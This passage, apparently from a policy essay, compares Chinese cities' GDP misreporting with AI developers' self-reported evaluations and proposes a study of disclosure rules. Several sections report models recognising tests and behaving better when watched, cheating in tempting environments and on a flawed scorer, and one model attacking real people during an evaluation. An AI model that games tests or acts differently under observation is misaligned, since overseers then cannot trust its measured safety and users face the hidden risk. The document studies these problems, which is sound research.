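A city publishes one GDP total a year, while a developer may publish dozens of scores in a day, some easy to check and others impossible to check. Researchers can compare the two kinds of score within one company, so a difference between them could not be due to some companies being more honest than others. The Chinese study could not fully rule out similar differences in honesty between cities.

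### High scores for ability, low scores for danger

Mayors wanted a high GDP figure but a low pollution figure, much as AI developers want low risk scores. The Chinese study provides little evidence on how disclosure affects figures that mayors want to keep low, because cities did not have to publish their emissions on WeChat.

Careless testing affects developers' claims about capability and safety in opposite ways. A model has to solve a hard problem to show that it can, so a developer that tests carelessly will probably understate what its model can do. A low risk score depends on testers not finding dangerous behavior, so careless testing makes the model look safer. Suppose a model tries to get around its restrictions in 2% of runs. A developer that does 200 runs has less than a 2% chance of seeing no attempts. One that does only 20 runs has a 67% chance, so it could publish a clean record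 without inventing or hiding anything.

The two aims can also conflict. A developer that argues its models are too weak to be dangerous undermines that argument if it exaggerates their abilities. Weak capabilities were METR's main reason for accepting Anthropic's low rating. Cities face a milder version of this conflict, because reporting factories that don't exist implies more pollution.

### Who would notice a false claim?

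Business customers can spot inflated claims about a model's ability, much as residents who walk past an idle factory can spot inflated GDP figures. A programmer who uses a model every day may notice that it fixes fewer bugs than the developer implied at launch, just as users noticed the problem with Llama 4 Maverick. But ordinary use reveals almost nothing about whether a model would deceive its developer or help someone make a weapon if its safeguards failed, and few people can judge tests of those things.

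In the model of misreporting, a larger audience reduces exaggeration only if s × q × F is greater than b₁. Suppose specialists make up 1% of the audience (s) and each has a 50% chance of disproving a false claim (q). If b₁ is 1, the penalty F must exceed 200, four times its value in the earlier example. A penalty that large may be achievable. The model counts all challenges equally, but one convincing report by an expert, repeated in the press, can do more damage than hundreds of comments on a message board. Counting participants is a poor way to measure scrutiny of an AI developer, although it is reasonable for a city.

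An AI developer's competitors have the money, skill and motive to check its reported evaluations. A mayor's rivals also had a motive to check reported growth, but they had growth figures of their own to protect. AI companies may be just as wary of starting an argument about flattering test settings, and they cannot test a model that a competitor keeps in-house.

A good check may have little effect if people ignore the result. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis publish independent scores after release, but that people most often cite other scores.

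### Nobody fills the party's role

Residents' complaints could change a Chinese city's GDP figures only if city officials expected their superiors to act on the complaints. Those superiors set the growth target and judged the results, and they could inspect the city's records and end an official's career. No one has all of these powers over an AI company. A board can dismiss the chief executive, but shareholders gain from impressive scores, much as provincial leaders gained from their cities' growth. Customers can leave, but they cannot inspect the company's records. Regulators can fine the company, and in Europe they can test a model themselves, but they do not choose who runs the company.

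Superiors in China could also weaken local governments' motive to exaggerate growth by giving it less weight when assessing them, but nobody can order investors to care less about benchmarks.

Punishment also has less time to work against AI developers. An inflated GDP figure gets harder to sustain each year, but a developer may replace its model within months, after which an exaggerated score for the old model matters much less.

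A powerful superior does not guarantee accuracy, however. The cities in Fujian gave their districts top ratings after the NBS found fraud there. An AI company answers to several groups with different interests, so it cannot escape all consequences by satisfying one of them.

### When a model recognises the test

A city's lights don't get brighter when a satellite measures them, but a language model may behave differently during a test. If it does, its developer can report the score honestly and still mislead everyone, including itself.

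Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. The score was the probability that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest did best. The exact ranking is less certain because judgements of the real interactions also depended on which model had written the replies.

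Because the researchers asked the models directly, their benchmark does not measure how often a model raises the question unprompted. In a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. But in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

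Some evidence suggests that models act on the suspicion that they are being tested. For each record in its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal workings, and a judge then scored how strongly they linked awareness of testing to what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

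*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, which suggests that its good results in obvious traps may not carry over to other work.

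Other researchers have found smaller effects, or effects in the opposite direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

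These results may be compatible. The line that made Fable 5.2 cheat less mentioned a test, but it also revealed that the test measured behaviour. Cues about what the tester wants may affect a model's behaviour more than cues that it is being tested.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the AISI exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

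Repeating a developer's test can reproduce a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it classifies its situation as a test. Chinese auditors who opened a factory's books did not have this problem. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 1% of cases that it classifies as tests and in 10% of other cases. If it classifies 90% of tests correctly, testers will measure a rate of 1.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). If it misclassifies 20% of real use as tests, the true rate in use is 8.2% (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%). An outsider who repeats the developer's test will also get about 1.9% and confirm a figure that is less than a quarter of the real one.

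Evaluators have two partial remedies when models recognize that they are being tested. They can refuse to vouch for the result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator did so because a frontier model too often mentioned being tested. They can also make tests more realistic. UK AISI simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models suspected a test much less often there than in the standard version of the tool.

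### A study that could test the claim

Cities and AI developers differ in too many ways for the Chinese result to show whether disclosure makes developers' self-reported evaluations more accurate only where outsiders are already checking. Researchers would have to test that directly.

The outcome would be a developer's published score minus an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark. For risk scores, it would be the independent score minus the published one, so that a positive gap always favours the developer. The change to study would be a new duty to disclose. Existing state laws are a poor choice because they mainly concern catastrophic risk, and California's already covers most of the companies that New York's will. New York's oversight office could create a better one to study by requiring developers to publish every test result with its settings.

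Before the duty began, the researchers would rate each benchmark's verifiability and count how often outsiders had recently tested models on it. They would then estimate:

gap = β₁ × duty + β₂ × duty × prior attention + β₃ × duty × verifiability + developer effect + benchmark effect + period effect + error

The important coefficient is β₂, the interaction effect. If it is negative, disclosure reduces the gap more where outsiders were already paying attention. In the model of misreporting, attention helps only when a claim can be checked, so the researchers should also estimate β₂ separately for claims that are easy to check and those that are hard to check.

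Open-weight developers that fall below the law's thresholds could serve as the comparison group. Anyone can test their models both before and after the duty begins, so access to them stays the same. Many are Chinese, and SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers' excess scores, which makes the comparison more reasonable. Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers:

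| Developers and benchmarks | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, already watched | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Not covered, already watched | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Covered, previously ignored | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Not covered, previously ignored | 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

The duty's estimated effect is −1.5 points on watched benchmarks and +0.5 on ignored ones, so the interaction effect is −2 points. That would match the pattern in the Chinese cities. The researchers should also keep counting outside tests after the duty begins. If outsiders started testing on the ignored benchmarks and the gaps there then shrank, disclosure would have led to the scrutiny it depends on to work.

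### What could spoil the study

A gap between a company's reported score and an independent one is visible only where somebody outside the company has run the test. Reuel and colleagues found that few published results have a second one to compare with, so there is almost no data on the claims outsiders have ignored, which matter most here. Researchers also can't assume that those claims are less accurate. Outsiders may test the scores they already distrust, which would make the known gaps larger than average.

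The researchers would therefore have to produce the missing scores themselves by choosing claims at random and testing them without warning, because an announced test would be scrutiny and could change what they were trying to measure. They could still test old open-weight models, but not closed models that developers have withdrawn. To run companies' private tests, they would need the companies' cooperation. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand such tests to independent organisations, which would run them on more models and keep the questions secret.

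Another obstacle is the number of tests needed. The confidence interval around SPAR's average gap of 5.0 points implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. With n comparisons in each of the eight groups (the table's four, before and after), the standard error of the interaction effect is about 11 × √(8/n). Researchers would need about 15,000 comparisons in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. If they could reduce the standard deviation to 3 points by copying the developers' settings exactly, about 1,100 would be enough. Even then, results from a dozen companies might not generalize well to others, although comparing watched and ignored claims within each company would help.

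Settings also affect what a gap means. Testers could run each model twice, once as the developer did and once with a common harness, and split the gap in two:

published score − common score = (published score − score with developer's settings) + (score with developer's settings − common score)

The first part would reveal errors and fabricated results, and the second would show the benefit of choosing a favourable method. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the first part was zero and the second was 37.2 points.

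Developers might respond to the duty by dropping benchmarks where they expected outsiders to contradict their scores. The average gap would then shrink even if the remaining scores were no more accurate, so the researchers would need to record which benchmarks were dropped. They would also need to save each launch post as soon as it appeared, since a developer can revise its figures within hours, as OpenAI did with Astra's.

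Models' ability to recognize tests could distort the comparison between groups as well. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) says that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months. If developers and outsiders use tests that differ in realism, such a rapid change could alter the gaps in one group for reasons unrelated to disclosure.

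If a developer and an outside evaluator use the same test, their scores may match and still both be wrong. For safety claims, the researchers would need to measure a second outcome, the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen could measure this because OpenAI has records of how people use its models. Outside researchers would have to ask each developer for its records.
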